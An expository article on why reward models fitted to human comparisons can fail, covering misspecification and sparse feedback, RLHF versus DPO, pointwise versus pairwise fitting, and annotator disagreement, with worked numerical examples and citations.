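# Model misspecification and sparse feedback as limits of learning rewards from human preferences

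## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons, and two ways the fit can fail

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues documents well, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer to train the model on, but people can pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number estimating how good people would find it. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

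Developers want the reward model to recover a human utility, called the *true reward* and usually written $r^*$. This can fail for two reasons. One is *misspecification*, where the reward model cannot represent the true reward or its assumptions do not fit the way people choose. The other is *sparse feedback*, where the choices contain too little information to identify the true reward.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About an hour of these comparisons was enough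 to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

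Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated the problems that better practice could fix from those built into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, went through the mathematics and singled out incorrect generalization, misspecification and sparse feedback as weaknesses of the reward model.

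Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses, because it costs much less than human feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer variant in which an AI judge grades a response against a written list of criteria.

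Reward models fitted to human preferences are still used where no program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of open-ended helpfulness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add safety, tone and style, and conclude that rewards from automatic checks complement RLHF rather than replace it. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though there is little transparency about the process. Some researchers combine the two signals. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) rank responses first by checked correctness and then by a learned preference score.

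When an AI judge replaces the human, developers often still fit a reward model to the judge's comparisons, so both limits remain. Developers also have to ask whether the judge chooses as people would.

### From a pair of responses to a trained model

For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues started with about 33,000 prompts from users of OpenAI's interface and from hired contractors. For each prompt, their models generated several complete answers, called *responses*. An *annotator*, one of about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, ranked four to nine of these responses. Each ranking breaks down into *comparisons*, labels that record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

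The reward model is itself a language model, here one with six billion parameters, whose final layer the researchers replaced with an output of a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. To fit it, they needed a *choice model*, an assumed rule linking rewards to the choices that annotators make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952:

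$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response, and with a gap of 3, the chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

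Fitting means adjusting the network until the choices that annotators actually made come out as likely as possible. In practice developers minimize the log-loss over the dataset $D$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a comparison and $y_l$ the other one:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the network scores response A one point above response B. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. When many annotators judge the same pair, the loss is lowest where the predicted percentage who prefer A equals the actual percentage, so if 73 out of 100 prefer A, the fitted gap is about 1. The size of the gap therefore depends entirely on how often annotators disagree, and it is a reliable measure of quality only to the extent that the choice model is accurate.

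Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between the scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

The last step trains the language model. Researchers call it the *policy* and treat it as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The standard objective is

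$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of what the policy produces. The second is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price. The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out:

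$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

(Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

The exponential magnifies reward gaps when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. These factors are the same even if the gap is an error in the reward model. With enough optimization pressure, a rising reward-model score stops tracking the true reward, which researchers call overoptimization.

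### Misspecification

Every reward model has a *reward class*, the set of reward functions it can represent. The simplest case in Liu and colleagues' survey is a linear model, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If none of the features indicates whether a quoted statistic is real, no choice of weights will reward real statistics over invented ones. A full network has a far larger reward class, but its only input is still the text. Casper and colleagues point out that human feedback also depends on context missing from the text, and that people's preferences change over time.

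Even when the reward class is large enough, annotators may not choose as the choice model assumes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the reward gap between the two options grows, but people also misclick on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Such a person gets the most obvious comparison right only 95% of the time. Without this correction, a Bradley-Terry fit to that 95% estimates a gap of about 3, whether the true gap is 10 or 300.

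The model also requires that if annotators prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they prefer A to C by four to one. People may not choose this way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that choices fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if, for every pair in the data, the ratio of wins to losses equals $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$, where $h$ is a positive score that depends only on the prompt and one response. They add that this condition may not hold when the winning response was made by editing the losing one.

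A reward model also gives each response a single score to represent everyone who labeled, even though annotators differ. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects. They call the standard approach "doubly-misspecified" because a reward function is already a poor fit for one person's values, and a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. The usual fit treats disagreement as noise, so it favors the majority's preferences. Chaudhari and colleagues use "misspecification" specifically for this averaging across annotators, and note that the averaged score may not match any actual person's preferences.

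Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward in the class fits, minimizing the log-loss finds the one whose predicted choice frequencies are closest on average to the real ones. The average is taken over pairs of responses, each weighted by how often it appears in the data. The reward that training reaches with unlimited data is called the *best-fitting reward* or, in statistics, the pseudo-true reward.

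The weighting of pairs in the dataset can change the fitted ranking even when the annotators stay the same. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores for the three responses can reproduce all three preferences. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting reward gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If the dataset consists mostly of comparisons between A and B, the best-fitting reward ranks the responses A, C, B. If it consists mostly of comparisons between B and C, the ranking is B, A, C.

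### Sparse feedback

Even if some reward in the class is exactly right and annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the labels may still be too sparse to identify that reward.

There are few of them, for a start. Chaudhari and colleagues put the usual amount of feedback for a language model at thousands to millions of data points, and they define two ratios to set this against what the model might encounter:

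$$\kappa = \frac{\text{prompts with feedback}}{\text{all possible prompts}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{responses with feedback}}{\text{all possible responses to those prompts}}$$

Both are extremely small. For example, the LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{450}$, responses of 100 tokens. A million comparisons contain at most two million responses. Even if all of them answered the same prompt, $\rho$ would be around $10^{-444}$.

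That number somewhat overstates the problem. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no policy will produce, and a network can score a response sensibly without having seen it in training. A more useful measure is *coverage*, which is how much of what the trained policy may produce is represented among the labeled responses. Coverage can also be poor. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from models trained only on human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then moved the policy away from those models. Many reward functions fit the labeled responses perfectly, but Chaudhari and colleagues argue that almost all of them are wrong on other responses.

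Pukdee and colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset matters when the number of labels is fixed. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, fitted the same kind of linear reward model to each set, and tested all four models on the same general instruction-following comparisons from a dataset called UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so "correctly" here means in agreement with that model. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own comparisons ranked 82% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the one trained on a dataset called SHP, and 74% and 75% for the two trained on datasets that emphasize safety. Pukdee and colleagues explain these results by the margin, which is the typical size of the reward gaps, and by what they call connectivity, which is roughly how well the training pairs constrain the differences that matter on the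 test data.

Each comparison also provides very little information. It has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit, and noise removes most of that. When the true reward gap between two responses is 1, the annotator picks the better one 73% of the time, and one label gives about 0.16 bits of information about which is better. When the gap is 0.1, the annotator is right 52.5% of the time, and one label gives about 0.002 bits.

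A ranking contains less information than the number of comparisons it yields would suggest, because those comparisons overlap. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but nine items can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, and they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt as a unit.

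Finally, each label applies to a complete response. An annotator who prefers one 300-word answer to another does not mark the sentence that decided the choice, and the reward model also gives its score only at the end. The training algorithm has to infer from many samples which of several hundred tokens were responsible for the score. Chaudhari and colleagues, who use the word "sparsity" only for this delay, note that it makes reinforcement learning harder and increases the number of samples it needs.

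### What more labels can fix

Whether more comparisons will improve a poor reward model depends on the kind of error. They reduce *sampling error*, which comes from having a limited number of labels, but not error from misspecification.

Pukdee and colleagues compared the two failures in a synthetic experiment with 16 items and a known true reward. In one version, the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, the researchers altered the choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. The table shows the average error in the predicted chance of each choice, in percentage points.

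| Comparisons | Choices follow Bradley-Terry | Choices do not |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

A thousandfold increase in data cut the error by 60% in the well-specified version and by about a third in the misspecified one. Yet both reward models approached the same best-fitting reward at a similar pace, and at the largest sample the misspecified model was, if anything, slightly closer to it. Its training was successfully reducing the log-loss, but its predictions were still well off. The error of 6.6 was still falling slightly, so its limit is probably a little lower, but according to the theory that limit is above zero.

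More labels of the same kind also fail to help when the true reward is not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it. This happens when different rewards induce exactly the same preferences, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The reward's undetermined zero point is harmless by this standard, because a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt cancels out of the formula for the trained policy.

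Some ambiguities remain no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind annotators make. If they compare polite responses only with each other, and blunt responses only with each other, a reward model with enough labels will learn the correct reward differences within each group. But if its reward class is flexible, the data don't determine whether the polite group as a whole should score above or below the blunt group. This matters because the policy has to choose between polite and blunt responses. A few hundred comparisons between the two groups would settle the question.

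These errors are hard to tell apart in a real project because reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on labels. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models may have been about as accurate as noise in the labels allowed. If the true reward gap were 1 for every pair, a perfect reward model would match 73% of the labels. But a reward model would also score 73% if 73% of annotators firmly wanted one thing, 27% firmly wanted another, and the model always favored the majority.

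## When the reward model cannot represent the true reward: RLHF and DPO compared

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between hedged answers, which warn the reader that they may be wrong, and answers without the warning. The warning raises the true reward by 2 points on uncertain questions, such as whether a new drug will prove safe, and lowers it by 2 on settled ones, such as the capital of France. Annotators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the developer has unlimited labels. The only flaw is that the reward class gives hedging a single weight $w$ for all questions.

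Suppose also that 80% of the pairs come from settled questions. Annotators choose the hedged answer in $\sigma(-2)$, or 11.92%, of those pairs, and in $\sigma(2)$, or 88.08%, of the pairs from uncertain questions. Over the whole dataset, the hedged answer wins this often:

$$0.8 \times 0.1192 + 0.2 \times 0.8808 = 0.2715$$

The fit reproduces this frequency, so $\sigma(w) = 0.2715$, which gives

$$w = \ln\frac{0.2715}{0.7285} \approx -0.99$$

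The right weight is +2 for uncertain questions and −2 for the others, but the fitted weight is −0.99 for all questions. More data reduces the standard error of $w$, from about 0.07 with 1,000 comparisons to about 0.002 with a million, but doesn't correct the weight. Changing the mix of questions moves the weight (to 0 if half the pairs come from uncertain questions, and to +0.99 if 80% do), but no mix makes it right for both kinds.

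If we train a policy on this reward model with $\beta = 1$, starting from one that hedges half the time, the trained policy hedges 27% of the time on every question. The ideal policy would hedge 88% of the time on uncertain questions and 12% on settled ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy hedges about once in 19,000 answers, even when the question is about the new drug.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what users ask. If a plain answer counts as 0, the average true reward rises from −1 to about 0 on settled questions and falls from 1 to about 0 on uncertain ones. For users who ask uncertain questions 80% of the time, the overall average true reward drops from 0.6 to 0, while the average score the reward model assigns rises from −0.49 to 0.

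An accuracy check would miss the problem, because this reward model predicts 73% of the labels correctly. Its overall prediction that hedged answers win 27% of the time is also exactly right. The developer would have to sort the comparisons by kind of question to see that hedged answers win 12% of the time on one kind and 88% on the other. With a separate weight for each kind, 1,000 comparisons from the same mix would be enough to estimate the −2 to within about 0.1 and the +2 to within about 0.2.

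### DPO and its implicit reward

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model, so it might seem to escape the problem. It takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Putting the remaining term into the log-loss gives the DPO loss:

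$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made one response ten times as likely as under the starting model and another half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.23 and −0.07, so the policy's implied prediction is that annotators prefer the first response 57% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy to make these predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible.

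DPO therefore also has a reward class, which consists of the implicit rewards of all the policies that the network can represent. In the hedging example, if the policy can hedge at different rates on uncertain and settled questions, DPO learns implicit rewards of +2 and −2 for hedging and reaches the ideal policy. If the policy can only hedge at one rate, DPO learns an implicit reward of −0.99 on both kinds of question, as the reward model did.

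### Which method wins when a class is too small

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward class, the policy class or both are too small. An earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), derived error bounds for both methods with linear rewards and log-linear policies.

The main comparison assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. It evaluates both RLHF and DPO by the true reward minus the KL penalty. A policy class is adequate if it contains the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which maximizes this objective.

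| Reward class | Policy class | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie |
| Adequate | Too small | RLHF, or a tie |
| Too small | Adequate | DPO, or a tie |
| Too small | Too small | Depends on the details |

When the reward class can represent the true reward and the policy class can represent the ideal policy, RLHF recovers the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, and then finds the ideal policy. DPO finds the same policy directly.

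When only the policy class is too small, RLHF has the advantage. Its first step learns the true reward, and its second step searches for the available policy that earns the most of it. DPO searches for the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts annotators' choices, and that policy can earn less of the true reward.

The difference can be large. In a variant of the hedging example, a warning improves answers by 6 on the 20% of questions that are uncertain and worsens them by 1 on the 80% that are settled. The reward model can now distinguish the two kinds of question, but the policy must hedge at the same rate on both. Hedging is worth $0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 1 = +0.4$ on average, so RLHF increases it. But the hedged answer wins only 41% of comparisons, because even a gain of 6 can win at most the 20% of comparisons that involve uncertain questions. The best-fitting single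 weight is −0.34, so DPO reduces hedging. From a starting policy that hedges half the time, with $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF produces a policy that hedges on 98% of questions, and DPO produces one that hedges on 3%. The average true reward is 0.39 with RLHF and 0.01 with DPO.

DPO is a misspecified estimator here, a diagnosis that appears in the title of a 2026 paper by Gopalan and colleagues. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. RLHF's success depends on learning that the gain is 6. It can infer this only from how rarely annotators prefer the plain answer on uncertain questions, which is about once in 400 comparisons. If annotators sometimes misclick, the inferred gain will be wrong.

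When only the reward class is too small, the advantage switches to DPO. This happens in the original hedging example if the policy can tell the two kinds of question apart. RLHF's second step optimizes the wrong reward perfectly, and the policy's extra capacity goes unused because the reward model scores hedging the same way on both kinds of question. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model, so it learns both effects of hedging from the same comparisons.

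When the reward class and the policy class are both too small, neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general. But if the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of rewards, so they arrive at the same policy.

In this matched case, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. In online DPO, annotators compare responses from the policy as it trains, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. The new comparisons change which pairs count most in the fit, which changes the result when the model is misspecified.

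For example, suppose short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and −2, and the starting policy produces each a third of the time. The reward model and the policy can each adjust for length only through a single weight per step up in length. If the dataset contains only short and medium answers, the fitted weight is +2 per step. With $\beta = 1$, both RLHF and DPO then produce long answers 87% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0 to −1.5. Online DPO would soon show annotators many long answers, which they would reject. Its weight settles at about −0.37, which gives an average true reward of about +0.2. The best possible weight on the penalized objective is about −0.5, so online DPO gets close even though its reward class cannot represent the true reward.

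Most of this gain comes from the new labels. A developer using RLHF could also collect comparisons on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. In the matched case, each full refit on the same pairs would again give the same policy as DPO. So the result is better evidence for collecting labels during training than for preferring DPO over RLHF.

### With a limited number of comparisons

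Even if both classes are adequate, one method may need more comparisons than the other. Shi and colleagues construct a case where RLHF needs fewer because the true reward (not the labels) is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of the $d$ available features.

A reward model can take advantage of this by looking for a reward that uses few features. DPO has a harder time because a policy writes one token at a time. Take a response of two tokens, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The ideal policy chooses the first token with probability

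$$\pi^*(y_1\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\sum_{y_2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x,y_1)\,\exp\!\big(r^*(x,y_1,y_2)/\beta\big)$$

The sum runs over every possible continuation, so the policy's first-token probabilities must account for how good the continuations of each token will be. The choice of first token can therefore depend on many features even when the reward depends on only a few. The reward model avoids this problem because it scores the complete response.

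With $n$ comparisons, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error in estimating the reward is at least of order $d/n$, written $\Omega(d/n)$. For RLHF, with a penalty that pushes most feature weights to zero (an $\ell_1$ penalty), they prove that the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, RLHF's bound looks far better, but the two bounds shrink at different speeds. They cross where

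$$\frac{d}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}, \qquad\text{that is, at}\qquad n = \frac{d^2}{k\log d}$$

For example, if 500 of 10,000 features matter, the bounds cross at about 22,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. With fewer comparisons, DPO's minimum error would be higher than RLHF's maximum error, which would prove that RLHF is better. With more, the bounds don't show which is better.

The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is roughly 100 million comparisons, far past the crossing. At that size, the lower bound for DPO is about 0.0001 and the upper bound for RLHF is about 0.007. RLHF may well be more accurate there, but these bounds don't show it.

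Shi and colleagues also analyze a stricter fit, which allows at most $k$ nonzero weights (an $\ell_0$ constraint). The standard error rate for such fits is of order $k\log d/n$, which shrinks as fast as $d/n$ as $n$ grows, so the comparison with DPO no longer depends on $n$. This supports their conclusion much better. But finding the best $k$ features means searching over an enormous number of combinations.

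The advantage is then a factor of about $d/(k\log d)$, or about 109 if only 10 of 10,000 features matter. But Shi and colleagues give values of $k/d$ between 4.2% and 7.5%, which imply a factor of only 1.4 to 2.6 with 10,000 features. The unknown constants could easily double that factor or eliminate the advantage. RLHF also gets this advantage only if it uses the sparsity when fitting the reward model. An ordinary linear reward model, fitted by minimizing the log-loss without favoring sparse solutions, also has an error of order $d/n$.

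The finite-sample result gives a reason why RLHF might need fewer labels than DPO, but it doesn't establish how many fewer for a language model. The error from having too few labels goes away with more comparisons of the same kind, unlike the error in the hedging example.

### Errors that cancel in comparisons

Some misspecification does no harm. Suppose people rate answers to medical questions 4 points lower than answers to other questions, whatever the answer. A reward class that can't represent the subject of the prompt can't reproduce those ratings. But the 4 points apply to every response to a medical prompt, so they affect neither comparisons between responses to the same prompt nor the best policy.

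The same 4 points can badly distort the reward model if a developer fits it to the ratings directly. Suppose hedging improves every answer by exactly 1 point. Plain and hedged answers get ratings of 2 and 3 on medical questions, and 6 and 7 on others. Half the questions are medical, and 80% of the answers to those are hedged, compared with 20% of the answers to other questions. The average rating is then 3.8 for hedged answers and 5.2 for plain ones. A model whose only input is whether an answer is hedged will give hedging a weight of −1.4, because most hedged answers are to medical questions, which get lower ratings. Fitting the differences between answers to the same question gives the correct weight of +1.

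Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied this choice in general. They assume that the true reward has the form

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

where the reward class contains $f^*$ but the prompt-only term $b^*$ can be anything. Pointwise regression fits the observed ratings, and pairwise regression fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. When the reward class is finite, their error bound for the pointwise method includes a misspecification term that additional data does not remove. The bound for the pairwise method has no such term. They also construct a case in which the pointwise method fails and the pairwise method picks the best response with a probability that quickly approaches one as the number of prompts grows.

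For linear reward models, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise method is always better. The pairwise method takes differences, which removes the bias from $b^*$ but also loses information when the responses to a prompt hardly differ in the features that matter. Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each, varying how often the responses to a prompt included both good and bad ones. With no prompt-only term, the pointwise method did better in every run in which both kinds could occur. When the less common kind made up only 2% of responses, the pointwise method did better at first, but the pairwise method did better once the prompt-only term grew large enough.

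Lee and colleagues then tried both methods on real language-model responses. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, generated 1,000 responses to each with a small Llama model, and rated the responses with three existing reward models. They trained linear models on 800 of the prompts and used them to pick good responses to the other 200. They measured regret, which is how far the average reward of the chosen responses falls short of the best available.

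With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. With 512, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few projects have close to that many labels per prompt (InstructGPT had at most nine), so the advantage may be smaller or absent in practice.

The pairwise method in these experiments also learned from numerical differences, which contain more information than annotators provide when they only pick the better response. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley-Terry fits, and whether rewards in language-model applications have the form they assume. A score with an unknown prompt-only term also can't be used to compare responses to different prompts, for instance to find the conversations that went worst.

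The hedging error from the start of this section doesn't cancel this way. The value of hedging depends on the prompt and the response together, so the error remains in the difference between a hedged and a plain answer.

### Whether large reward models are ever too small

A reward model with billions of parameters can surely learn that hedging suits some questions better than others, so the example is not realistic. The question is whether anything similar happens with large networks.

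Shi and colleagues note that developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, the sizes used for the largest InstructGPT model. DPO has the advantage if the smaller network can't follow a long proof that the larger one can write, because it would then have to score proofs by how they look. But parameter counts are weak evidence, because judging an answer can take less capacity than producing it. A small reward model may recognize a good joke that the policy can't write, which would favor RLHF.

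A more convincing reason for a large reward model to fall short is context missing from the text, such as facts about the user. DPO doesn't help with this, because the policy reads the same text. Both classes are too small, and the remedy is to put the missing facts into the prompt. (If the facts are in the text but always occur together with something else in the training data, the reward class may be large enough and the labels still can't separate the two.)

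Developers also restrict reward models on purpose. The linear models of Lee and colleagues could only learn weights for a fixed set of 3,072 numbers per response. Such models take little compute to train and need few labels, but the set of rewards they can represent is small, even if the language model that produced the numbers has billions of parameters.

When the reward model and the policy start from similar networks of similar size, their classes probably overlap a lot. The theory then predicts only a small difference between RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If one does clearly better in practice, the reason is more likely to be the number of comparisons, whether annotators label new responses during training, or how well the optimization works. Better results from DPO are therefore poor evidence, on their own, that the reward class was too small.

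A more direct test is to fit reward models of several sizes to the same large set of comparisons. If the larger models predict new labels better, the smaller ones may be unable to represent part of the true reward, although larger pretrained networks also tend to learn more from each label. Repeating the test with more comparisons helps to separate these explanations, because the gap should shrink toward zero if the larger models only learn faster, but level off above zero if the smaller ones cannot represent the true reward.

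## Annotators who disagree, fitted with a single reward

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. Each of them chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The developer asks a different, randomly chosen person for every label and doesn't record who gave it. A then wins this often:

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) = 0.6 \times 0.8808 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 = 0.5285$$

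The fitted reward reproduces this frequency, so it scores A above B by $\ln(0.5285/0.4715) = 0.11$. But B has the higher average utility, by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 2 = 2.8$. If a policy starts by producing A and B equally often, training it on the fitted reward with $\beta = 0.1$ raises A's share to 76%. Training it on average utility would reduce A's share to almost zero.

This happens because $\sigma$ levels off as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 10 already chooses it 99.995% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change that person's labels. If the 40% preferred B by 1,000, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

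A common practice makes this worse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many projects reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. A would then win every comparison, and the fitted gap would grow from 0.11 to the largest value the training procedure allows.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would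 rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

With hidden context, the fitted reward provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the dataset.

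To derive this, take one prompt with $m$ responses, unlimited labels and every pair equally common, and let the reward model give each response any score. Write $p(y,z)$ for the fraction of labels that prefer $y$ to $z$. At the minimum of the log-loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z\neq y}p(y,z)$$

In other words, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Now add ½ to both sides, as if $y$ also tied with itself, and divide by $m$. The right side becomes the Borda count $B(y)$, and the left side becomes a function of $r(y)$:

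$$f\big(r(y)\big) = B(y), \qquad f(t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\sigma\big(t-r(z)\big)$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it increases with $t$. So one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If annotators always choose the response they like better, the Borda count is also an average of percentiles. It replaces each person's utility for a response with that response's rank among all the responses for that person, then averages the ranks. The ranks don't record how much more a person likes their first choice than their second.

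Annotators' disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and a mild technical condition holds. Ordinary noise may meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't because people disagree about that advice far more than about other advice.

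Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the fitted reward favors a mediocre compromise. Three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
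| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons and so have the highest Borda count. The fitted reward puts them ahead by only 0.013, so this error would matter only if a policy were optimized very hard. Training is more likely to fail to move the policy away from medium summaries.

The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated group utilities for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, the ranking changed after shifting less than 23% of the probability between answers. The utilities come from the percentage of each group that picked each answer, so this tests the voting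 rule on realistic disagreements but doesn't test any reward model.

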